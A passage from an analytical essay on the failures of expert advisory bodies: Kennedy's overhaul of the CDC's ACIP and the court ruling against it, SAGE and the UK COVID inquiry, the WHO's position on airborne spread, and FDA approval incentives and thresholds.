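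Kennedy misstated what the figure means. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* (2025) traces it to a 2009 audit of the disclosure forms that members of all the CDC's advisory committees had submitted in 2007. The audit found omissions on 97% of the forms. These omissions are a sign of careless checking, but not necessarily of conflicts of interest.

Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, counted the conflicts that ACIP members had declared at 99 voting meetings. The share of members with a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. The averages over longer periods show the same decline:

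| Period | Any conflict | Research funding | Consulting | Shares, royalties or ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 27.8% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 2008–2015 | 13.1% | 12.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2016–2024 | 6.2% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Usually 13 or 14 voting members attended, so the latest average is less than one person per meeting. Most of the remaining conflicts were research grants. Members with a current conflict also had to stay out of discussions and votes on the product concerned.

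These figures cover only what members declared, so they may miss some conflicts. They may also overstate the problem, because the CDC's records include past relationships. Peter Lurie, who also led the 2006 study of conflicts on FDA committees, said that Kennedy was right about the importance of conflicts but "wrong that it is present at substantial levels", according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*.

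### Kennedy's case and his new committee

On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He had called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*).

Kennedy and his supporters have other arguments that do not depend on the 97% figure:

- Some members were last-minute appointees of the Biden administration, according to a summary of Kennedy's case in AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows*. The health department said that 13 of the 17 had joined in 2024, and that without the dismissals Trump could not have appointed a majority until 2028.
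- The lawyer Aaron Siri, in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, argues that the old members cared about promoting vaccines and paid little attention to their safety.
- Government lawyers described the American vaccine schedule as "a high outlier in the international community".
- The American Academy of Pediatrics, the doctors' group that led the opposition, takes money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* (2026). The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, the campaign group that Kennedy used to chair.

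The complaint about timing is the most serious of these. If accountability means what Roberts said it does, a newly elected president should not have to wait until the end of the term for a committee that reflects the election. Siri's charge resembles James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, and a count of financial conflicts cannot refute it. But Siri offers no evidence that manufacturers caused the members' outlook, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires. The comparison with other countries is a reason to review the schedule, but it does not show that the United States recommends too many vaccines, because countries differ in their diseases and health systems.

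Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals. The CDC normally spent about two years choosing a member. It invited applications widely, collected references and declarations of conflicts of interest, and had a steering committee review the candidates. Murphy estimated that the new process could have taken four months at most, even if it had begun as soon as Kennedy took office. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups, calling them "special interest groups".

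The new committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it stopped routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccination and left each patient to decide with a clinician. It also recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December it voted 8 to 3 that parents should decide whether a newborn gets a hepatitis B vaccine if the mother has tested negative. The three dissenting votes suggest that Kennedy's appointees did not all think alike.

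Some of the largest changes bypassed the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. Trump had ordered a review, and the advice came from the heads of the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the agency that runs Medicare. Kennedy's committee took no part, although the supporting review cited two of its votes. If Kennedy replaced the advisers to get advice free of industry influence, it is odd that he did not consult the new ones on the biggest change.

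### The ruling and the empty committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and all the votes the new committee had taken. The ruling is preliminary, meaning he thought the groups were likely to win, and the case continues.

Murphy reasoned that Congress had tied insurance and other benefits to ACIP's recommendations, so the CDC had to at least consider those recommendations before changing the schedule. The government's lawyers argued that the courts had no power to review the CDC's decision. Murphy asked whether that would still be true if the CDC encouraged people to catch measles, and one of the lawyers said it would.

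Murphy applied the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of fair balance to ACIP's membership. The committee's charter, which Kennedy had signed, requires members to have knowledge of immunisation or expertise in vaccines. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience of vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management who had written two papers on vaccines.

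One of the suspended members, Retsef Levi, said he did not understand how the judge "has the qualifications by himself to assess that", according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026). The objection is reasonable, since Murphy is neither elected nor trained in vaccines. The government also gave him only the short biographies on the committee's website, and he accepted that fuller evidence might show more expertise. But he was mostly holding the department to its own written standards. The department can rewrite those standards, which limits how much the ruling can protect the committee. In June 2026 ACIP received a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

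The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At the hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron found it "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Cyprus Mail, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* (Malone and Glasspool Malone, 2026) adds that Barron doubted whether a law that lets courts postpone an agency's action could apply to appointments that had already taken effect. Robert Malone has a stake in the case as one of the suspended members, but the doubts he reports are the judge's. The appeal was still pending in mid-November.

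Meanwhile, the United States has no working vaccine committee. ACIP last met in December 2025. According to Jaxen (2026), in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, it has cancelled three meetings since the ruling, and the next is due in February 2027. The department is accepting nominations for new members until the end of December.

The delay already affects patients. In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but most insurers do not have to cover it without a recommendation from ACIP. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for the vaccine. If ACIP recommends a vaccine in January 2027, many private insurers may not have to cover it until January 2029.

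Professional bodies have tried to fill the gap with their own recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, and Kennedy warned the same day that doctors who departed from the CDC's list would lose their protection from lawsuits. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' recommendations "a Band-Aid" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace ACIP. The societies also cannot make insurers pay.

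Kennedy said that he dismissed the committee's old members to restore public trust. In a March 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, about four in ten Americans were confident that he gave them trustworthy health information, while 77% trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026). A study in *NEJM Evidence*, reported by the Russian news site The Insider (2026), found that the share of newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B dropped from 80% in 2022 to about 66% in 2026. The fall began in 2023, before Kennedy took office, and sped up afterwards, so the changes to the committee can explain only part of it.

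### Telling reform from politicisation

Before Kennedy, Scott Pruitt had also cited conflicts of interest as a reason for changing who gives advice. In 2017, as head of the EPA, he barred scientists who held EPA grants from its advisory committees, arguing that they could not be independent of an agency that funded them. Grant-holders may hesitate to criticise the agency, but the rule did not bar scientists funded by the companies that the EPA regulates. In 2020 a federal judge in New York and an appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had not justified the change, and the agency abandoned the rule.

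Democrats have replaced advisers too. Michael Regan, who ran the EPA under President Biden, dismissed the members of two of its main scientific committees in 2021, though he let them reapply. A court rejected a legal challenge to the new appointments, and in 2025 the Trump administration removed the Biden appointees, as Glasspool Malone and Malone (2026) point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*. They are right that replacing a whole committee is not new. But if every president does it, the committee's findings may start to change with elections, which would make its advice less useful to everyone.

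An official reforming a captured committee and one seeking more agreeable advice will both talk about conflicts of interest, dismiss members and appoint others. How they go about it is better evidence of their motive. A reformer has reason to remove only the members with conflicts and to choose replacements more carefully than before. Kennedy removed every member, although on average less than one per meeting had a conflict. He then shortened the selection process and left the new committee out of the largest decision. The evidence fits politicisation much better than reform, although Kennedy may sincerely believe that the old committee was captured.

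The First Circuit, the appeals court now considering the ACIP case, ruled in 2020 on another lawsuit over Pruitt's rule. It said, in a passage Murphy quotes, that agencies must "avoid inappropriate influences by both the appointing authority and any special interest". Staggered terms would help agencies avoid both. ACIP's members normally serve four years, so if their terms were evenly spread, a new president could fill a majority of the 17 seats in a little over two years without dismissing anybody. Kennedy had grounds for complaint because so many terms had begun in 2024.

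Staggering members' terms works only if officials cannot dismiss members early. *Slaughter* may allow Congress to prevent early dismissals, because its reasoning covers officials who exercise executive power, and a committee that only advises may not exercise any. But that argument weakens as Congress gives the advice more legal force, and ACIP's advice already determines what insurers must pay for.

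## Scientific advice during COVID-19

Some of the advice that Britain's senior scientific advisers gave in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic was wrong, and the country locked down a week later than it should have, according to the public inquiry that followed. Capture and politicisation do not explain this, since no industry had much to gain from the advice and no minister dismissed any of the advisers during the pandemic.

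In *Public health and expert failure*, the economist Koppl (2021) offers a theory of bad advice that applies even when nobody is pressing experts for a particular answer. He defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, and he assumes that experts have the same mixed motives as everybody else. Their honest mistakes tend to favour the results they want. An econometrician, for example, will search hard for errors in an unwelcome result but may check a welcome one less carefully, and so bias the work without meaning to.

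In Koppl's theory, the risk of failure depends mainly on whether the experts have rivals and whether they decide for the client or only advise. He gives these examples:

| | One source of expertise | Competing experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decides | Central bank monetary policy (highest risk) | School vouchers |
| Client decides | Religion under a theocratic state | Consumer magazines (lowest risk) |

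The risk also rises when a problem is complex, when the experts come from only a few disciplines, and when they have only one client, because they may then tell that client what it wants to hear.

The central bank example is hard to reconcile with the record of independent central banks on inflation, though an emergency committee has no published target to be judged against.

### How SAGE chose its members and reached a view

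Koppl's main case is Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). It advises ministers in a crisis but does not make decisions, and it has no permanent members. Koppl argues that it had a monopoly, because it was the government's main source of scientific advice and nobody had the job of challenging it. Its members generally worked unpaid, so they do not strictly meet his definition of an expert, though concern for their reputations could bias them much as payment could.

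Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired SAGE, with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, as co-chair. They drew up the first list of invitations with SAGE's secretariat. The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), reports in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that the list included people who had modelled epidemics in earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Vallance admitted a tendency to choose scientists who were already known. In the early months SAGE's behavioural science group had no time to search more widely, and only people who could get away from their ordinary jobs could contribute much. Researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling group, SPI-M-O. One of its members, Leon Danon of Bristol University, thought this made the advice less robust.

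Koppl also points out that Vallance owned £600,000 of shares in GlaxoSmithKline, which had a contract to develop a vaccine. He argues that when two people choose most of the committee, the public has reason to suspect bias whether or not there is any. He does not accuse Vallance of favouring the company.

SAGE's official advice was its minutes, which the secretariat wrote as a single agreed view and the co-chairs approved. This method dates from a 2010 review of the swine flu pandemic that recommended giving ministers one rounded statement. Whitty described the advice as a central view, with the spread of opinion around it where necessary. In practice the minutes left out minority opinions and only sometimes stated how confident the members were. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought that presenting one view gave ministers too few options and steered them down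 a particular route.

The chairs also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person and tried to convey the range of opinion. Officials who sat in on the meetings heard the arguments themselves. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, said that reaching a consensus delayed the advice by at most two days.

### January to March 2020

SAGE first met on 22 January 2020. Its members knew that the virus was spreading between people in Wuhan and that the true number of cases was almost certainly far higher than reported. By early February they had agreed to adapt the infection control guidance for pandemic flu.

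The plan that emerged was to slow the epidemic without trying to stop it, so that hospitals could cope and a large wave would not follow in the winter. On 5 March SAGE supported asking people with symptoms, and their households, to stay at home, starting within one to two weeks. On 13 March it reported that Britain had more cases than SAGE had thought, because the data were reaching the modellers five to seven days late. Its members still agreed unanimously that suppressing the virus completely would cause a second peak once the measures ended.

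Three days later SAGE advised further social distancing as soon as possible. That day Imperial College published a model which suggested that, even if the epidemic were slowed, about 250,000 people would die in Great Britain and demand for intensive care beds would be many times the supply. Johnson asked people to work from home and avoid pubs and theatres. He ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

The speed of the epidemic mattered greatly to the timing. On 16 March Johnson said that cases could double every five or six days. By 23 March SAGE estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Waiting a week multiplies infections by about 2.4 if they double every five and a half days, and by four if they double every three and a half. Advisers who assumed the slower growth would have thought they had more time than they did.

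According to Pym's summary for the BBC, the inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that scientists did not advise a change because they were unaware of this. Testing was too limited to show how far the virus had spread, which was one reason for the mistake. Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, which Hallett considered a mistake. The BBC reports that Vallance told the inquiry scientists had been "wrong" to think they could time the restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

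*Cascading expert failure*, which extends Koppl's theory, defines expert failure as advice that leaves clients worse off than they expected. The advice of early March failed by that definition, because ministers expected an epidemic that hospitals could manage but had to order people to stay at home within a fortnight.

### What the inquiries concluded

In October 2021, two House of Commons committees published *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, which examined these weeks. The report found that the gradual approach was a deliberate policy proposed by official scientific advisers, and that it was wrong. The committees took the ready agreement between ministers and advisers as a sign of "a degree of groupthink", in which members of a group stop questioning shared beliefs. They also thought Britain had paid too little attention to East Asian countries that had acted sooner. They recommended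 that scientists from other countries and a wider range of disciplines challenge SAGE's advice.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has more time than a parliamentary committee and more power to compel evidence. Its first report, the *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024), dealt with planning before 2020. It concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza and focused more on coping with the disease than on preventing its spread. It found that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, that few outsiders challenged them, and that groupthink often weakened their advice. It recommended "red teams", groups whose job is to attack a plan or argument, which Koppl had also proposed for SAGE.

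Hallett's second report, in November 2025, covered the decisions themselves and was less critical of the scientists. It found that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under great pressure and needed no fundamental change. That finding covers two years and 105 meetings, so SAGE could still have made serious errors in the first two months, but the finding fits poorly with the report's own account of early March.

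Hallett blamed much of the weakness of the early advice on ministers, who had not told the scientists what they wanted to achieve or which measures they would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, a modeller on SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that the group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Koppl quotes a similar account from the Institute for Government, a think tank, in which a SAGE member recalled ministers asking what they should do and scientists replying, "Well, what do you want to achieve?"

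Estimating how many people would die under each policy was a technical question, but deciding how much disruption to accept to save them was a value judgement that only ministers had the authority to make. Ministers did not make it, so the modellers had to guess, and they guessed that ministers would not consider a lockdown. Ministers therefore had no detailed assessment of lockdown, the policy they were about to need.

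The government also lacked good economic advice. SAGE did not cover economics, and the government never set up an equivalent group of economists. The Treasury did not estimate how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said that the effect of the virus and people's reactions to it were too uncertain to predict reliably. Yet a September 2020 briefing for the chancellor called a short lockdown "catastrophic" without analysing the economic damage from letting infections rise.

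Koppl considers the failure to weigh costs and benefits the clearest expert failure of the pandemic, and he blames it partly on the absence of economists from SAGE's core group. Economists might also have improved the epidemiology, because the standard models mostly ignored that people who fear infection reduce their contacts before anyone tells them to. Adding economists to SAGE would have been simple, but if the Treasury was right about the uncertainty, they could have offered only rough figures.

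Ministers told the public that they were "following the science", or used a similar phrase, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase suggested that SAGE had made the decisions, and it may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some scientists received. Outsiders could not check the scientific advice because the government withheld SAGE's minutes until 29 May. Vallance later agreed that the government should have published them from the start. By the end of April 2021, the government had released 684 SAGE papers and minutes, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*.

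### The 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's best-known figure is an estimate of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented. Its executive summary stated that modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Those figures imply a fall from about 48,000 deaths to 25,000.

Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to the inquiry's wording in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. He wrote that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of a model that depended on assumptions. He did not dispute the inquiry's view that the lockdown came too late.

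Humpherson also found that the summary had misdescribed the model. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist whose evidence the inquiry had used, confirmed to him that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the mandatory lockdown of 23 March forward by a week. The 23,000 figure therefore applies to a scenario in which distancing began on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives, because many people had already cut their contacts in the week after 16 March.

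In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definite. He noted that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" saved 23,000 lives, and that the academic paper behind the figure had not made its assumptions about voluntary measures clear. He maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence. That is fair, since infections were growing fast and an earlier lockdown would very probably have saved many lives. But the 23,000 figure is uncertain, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* still says that modelling "shows" it.

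Hallett's report criticises ministers for often treating scenarios, which show what might happen under stated assumptions, as forecasts of what would happen. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown. Newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when those "predictions" did not come true.

### Whether rival advisers would have helped

Koppl would divide SAGE into three teams that work separately and compete to persuade ministers. He cites his own laboratory experiment, in which three independent opinions improved results and further opinions added nothing. He would also have people with conflicting interests share the power to choose members, so that anyone the committee's omissions might harm would have a chance to object.

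Rival teams are useful only if they make different mistakes, as Koppl acknowledges. In March 2020 several universities were already modelling the epidemic and comparing their results, but all had little good data on how far the virus had spread. Three teams using the same late figures could easily have agreed on the wrong answer, and their agreement would have made ministers more confident in it. A team of doctors from Hong Kong or engineers who study ventilation might have helped more than another team of British epidemiologists.

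When expert advisers compete, a non-expert also has to choose between them. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, told the inquiry that a prime minister who heard several scientific opinions would ask which one to believe, and would end up relying on one person's view. Johnson found much of the science hard to follow. Vallance wrote in his notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand".

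On 20 September 2020 Johnson heard from rival experts, including Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor who doubted the case for new restrictions, and Anders Tegnell, the Swedish state epidemiologist. The next day SAGE recommended that the government consider a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Johnson chose weaker measures, and England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November. The inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened or even prevented that lockdown. The dissenters may not have changed Johnson's mind, since the Treasury also opposed a circuit breaker, but this case gives little support to the idea that competition among experts leads to better decisions.

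The Government Office for Science, which provides SAGE's secretariat, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that nobody had offered a convincing alternative to the SAGE model. Hallett largely agreed and kept the consensus method, but recommended that the office keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls for applications. She also wanted minutes to record how confident members were and why they were uncertain, and advisers to give ministers a list of options. Such a list would have been useful in early March, when it would have included a lockdown.

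### How the virus spread through the air

The World Health Organization (WHO) made a more lasting mistake about how people caught the disease. On 28 March 2020 it posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It believed that the virus travelled mainly on hands and surfaces and in droplets from coughs and sneezes, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. On that view, the sensible precautions were to wash hands and keep a short distance from other people. Ventilation and closely fitting masks mattered more if people were inhaling the virus in smaller particles, called aerosols, which can hang in the air of a room.

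Evidence that the virus spread through aerosols emerged early. On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Washington State, one of whom had symptoms, rehearsed for two and a half hours. The local health department counted 52 probable or confirmed infections among the others, and two people died. Early in April the physicist Lidia Morawska and a group of colleagues urged the WHO to recognise airborne spread, but did not persuade its infection control advisers. That July, 239 scientists supported an open letter by Morawska and the aerosol researcher Donald Milton. The WHO then accepted that airborne spread was possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but did not plainly describe the virus as airborne on its website until December 2021.

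The two sides of the dispute came from different disciplines. The WHO relied heavily on specialists in hospital infection control, who had learned that few respiratory diseases are airborne and that infection through close contact is a sign of droplet spread. Engineers and physicists replied that aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are also densest close to the person breathing them out, so infections at close range could not show which route was responsible. *How did we get here?* (2021), by Katherine Randall and colleagues, traced part of the confusion to medical guidance that particles larger than 5 microns fell quickly to the ground. Physicists put the threshold nearer 100 microns. The smaller number seems to have come from tuberculosis research, where it described particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

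The WHO had some reason to be cautious about calling the virus airborne, because medical masks that filter aerosols were scarce and hospitals would have needed them for many more staff. But it asked for much stronger evidence of spread by aerosols than it had ever had for spread by droplets. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist at the time, said in 2022 that she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier.

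Koppl's warning about narrow expertise fits this case better than it fits SAGE, because people who had the missing knowledge were asking the WHO to listen. Other evidence that pandemic committees were too narrow is weaker. *Experiences of Public Health Professionals Regarding Crisis Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of interview studies, reports that biomedical researchers and virologists tended to dominate expert committees, which often excluded sociologists and anthropologists, but this finding comes from only one study.

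Better advice alone might not have changed much. *Public Health Policy as Public Choice Failure* argues that American officials neglected ventilation standards because political incentives led them to appease a public tired of the pandemic.

### How well experts forecast the pandemic

In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter of Cambridge University asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the course of the pandemic. Their paper, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), covers four forecasts, such as how many people in Britain would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. For each one, people gave their best estimate and a range they were 75% sure would contain the answer.

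About 75,000 people died, while the median expert forecast was 30,000 and the median public forecast was 25,000. If people had judged their own uncertainty correctly, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the true figure, but only 44% of the experts' ranges and 12% of the public's did. Among members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, 16% of the ranges contained it.

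The experts knew more than the public but were far too sure of themselves. They also expected too few deaths, whereas some critics accused the modellers on SAGE of exaggerating the danger. However, these were not SAGE's forecasts, and the outcome depended on policies that nobody could predict in April. The result supports Hallett's request for confidence ratings, though an overconfident committee will also overstate its confidence in the minutes.

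### The argument over *In Covid's Wake*

The British inquiry criticised the government for acting too late. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, criticises governments, mainly American ones, for adopting long restrictions without good evidence that the benefits justified the costs. It cites plans written before 2020 that expressed doubt about whether such measures worked. In a 2019 report on pandemic flu, for instance, the WHO advised against quarantining exposed people or closing borders in any circumstances.

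Macedo and Lee also compare American states. Democratic states generally closed schools and businesses for longer than Republican ones, but the two groups had similar death rates until vaccines arrived. After that, more people died in Republican states, where fewer were vaccinated. They conclude that the longer closures probably saved few lives, while children lost schooling and poorer workers bore much of the burden.

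Critics find the comparison misleading. New York and its neighbours, which are mostly Democratic, had terrible outbreaks in spring 2020 before anybody could have prevented them, and those deaths raise the Democratic total whatever the states did afterwards. A 2021 study by Brian Neelon and colleagues found that death rates were lower in states with Republican governors until early July 2020 and higher from then until mid-December, when the data ended. This undermines the claim that policy made no visible difference before vaccines, though it does not prove that restrictions explain the difference, since people in those states may also have behaved differently by choice.

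The older plans were also more mixed than the book suggests. CDC guidance from 2007 recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks in a severe flu pandemic, along with other social distancing. The CDC had not planned for the much longer closures that many American school districts imposed, so Macedo and Lee's criticism of these closures is stronger than their criticism of the first lockdowns.

The critics' best evidence concerns the treatment of dissent. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed letting people at low risk live normally while protecting the vulnerable. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote to colleagues that the three were "fringe" epidemiologists and asked for a "devastating" published rebuttal. The proposal had serious flaws. It did not explain convincingly how to protect old people who lived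 with younger ones, and within months vaccines would have protected many of the people it would have allowed to catch the virus. But Collins led the main public funder of American medical research, so scientists who depended on its grants had reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

Collins later accepted part of the criticism. At a public event in 2023, he said that public health officials had made a mistake by attaching infinite value to saving a life and none to the disruption of other people's lives.

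## Regulators' errors of delay: drugs, tests and vaccines

Drug regulators, like the officials Collins criticised, can count one kind of harm and overlook another. People blame them for harm from a medicine they approved, but rarely for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented. Capture would make an agency too eager to approve an industry's products, whereas fear of blame can make it too reluctant, even when no company or minister has tried to influence anyone.

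Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, told senators that the agency could not find one congressional hearing that had investigated its failure to approve a drug, and that hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent that it had not tried to count them. Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes this testimony and explains the pattern by who can appear as a witness. A family can show what a bad drug did to their child, but someone who dies because a drug was not approved may never have heard of it.

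### Approving under the threat of blame

A simple rule shows how blame can change a decision. Let p be the probability that a drug works as hoped, B the number of lives it will save if it does, and H the number it will cost if it does not. A regulator who counts all lives equally should approve when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Blame gives the harm an extra weight, w (unrelated to the w in Peltzman's pricing model), so the regulator approves only when:

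pB > w(1 − p)H

Suppose p is 0.8, B is 1,000 lives and H is 1,500. The left side is 800 and the right side is 300w. With w = 1 the regulator approves the drug, which saves a net 500 lives on average. With w = 3 the right side is 900, so the regulator refuses the same drug on the same evidence.

The rule also gives the probability a regulator needs before approving, wH/(B + wH). In the example, this is 60% when w is 1 and about 82% when w is 3. A fearful regulator will therefore often ask for another trial instead of refusing outright, and patients wait while the company runs it.

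Other pressures can bring w below 1. Regulatory capture would do this, and so might angry patients or the deadlines that come with user fees. Seidman thinks that congressional interest helped L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, to win approval. A weight above 1 is not always a mistake, because many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. How much worse is a value judgement, but a weight that depends on which victims can attract publicity is harder to defend.

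Nobody can observe w directly, and a regulator who refuses a drug may honestly think p is low. Researchers have therefore mostly asked whether strict rules harmed patients more than they helped them.

### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962 an American company only had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law, but the drug's distributor had given it to about 1,200 American doctors for loosely supervised experiments. Some 20,000 patients took it, and ten of them gave birth to deformed babies. Congress responded by requiring proof that a drug worked, removing the time limit and putting human trials under FDA control.

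Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the law had reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether the fall would have happened anyway, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. This relationship predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

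Peltzman's evidence suggested that the missing drugs were not useless, so the fall mattered. Drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962 had 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, he reasoned, sales would have dropped as doctors learned better. He estimated that by 1970 patients were losing $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never arrived, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions about useless drugs, the law saved them only $100–150 million, and he thought the true saving was less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on Americans' prescription spending.

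He found no matching gain for the drug companies, which makes capture a poor explanation. He admitted he could not explain why a law that hurt the people it was meant to help remained so popular.

In response to Peltzman, FDA officials told Senate hearings in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had barely changed in 22 years, and that the law had therefore mostly removed trivial ones. Peltzman replied that the classification of drugs as important was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change.

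His use of sales to measure medical value is a more serious weakness. Steady sales show that doctors kept prescribing a drug, but a doctor with a few dozen patients can rarely tell whether it works, which is why regulators ask for controlled trials. Peltzman also checked the American Medical Association's assessments. By his deliberately harsh reading, eight of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 had no established benefit, compared with two of 94 from 1964 to 1970. The numbers are small, but they suggest the FDA was screening out some bad drugs as well as good ones.

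His count of missing drugs is more reliable, because a comparison with Britain supports it. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. The pharmacologist William Wardell studied the drugs that British patients could get and Americans could not, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained. One of the drugs Americans could not get was practolol, a heart drug. In the mid-1970s its maker withdrew the tablets because they could damage patients' eyes, so the FDA's caution had spared some Americans that harm.

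In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau conceded that any lag was "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws". Peltzman's study is therefore limited as evidence about blame, because it measured the effect of a law that officials would have had to enforce even if they had no fear of criticism.

Better evidence on officials comes from the FDA's heart drug reviewers. Staff told Seidman that one suspicious reviewer could block approvals, and that the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers then moved some of the strictest reviewers to other jobs. Associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused the managers of serving the industry. Government investigators concluded in 1977 that the managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods, but that the industry did not dominate the FDA. They found that the managers had acted on their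 own belief that the reviewers were too hostile to companies.

Peltzman's article also left out safety. In a longer study he judged that the law had not, by then, made drugs much safer or delayed any extraordinary advance. An economist working for a government review panel thought the evidence could not support a firm verdict on the law as a whole, and that still seems fair. The law probably kept many new drugs from patients, but Peltzman's estimate of their worth depends on trusting the judgement of the doctors who prescribed new drugs.

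### One threshold for every disease

A company testing a drug usually has to design its trial so that an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. A looser threshold would let more ineffective drugs through but reject fewer good ones.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the approval threshold that would do patients the least harm for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. They gave each disease a severity score between 0 and 1 by adding its deaths to the years its patients lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had it or died of it. They used this score as the harm per patient from rejecting a good drug. For the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, they used 0.07 for every disease, which is the score for harm from medical treatment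 in general.

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
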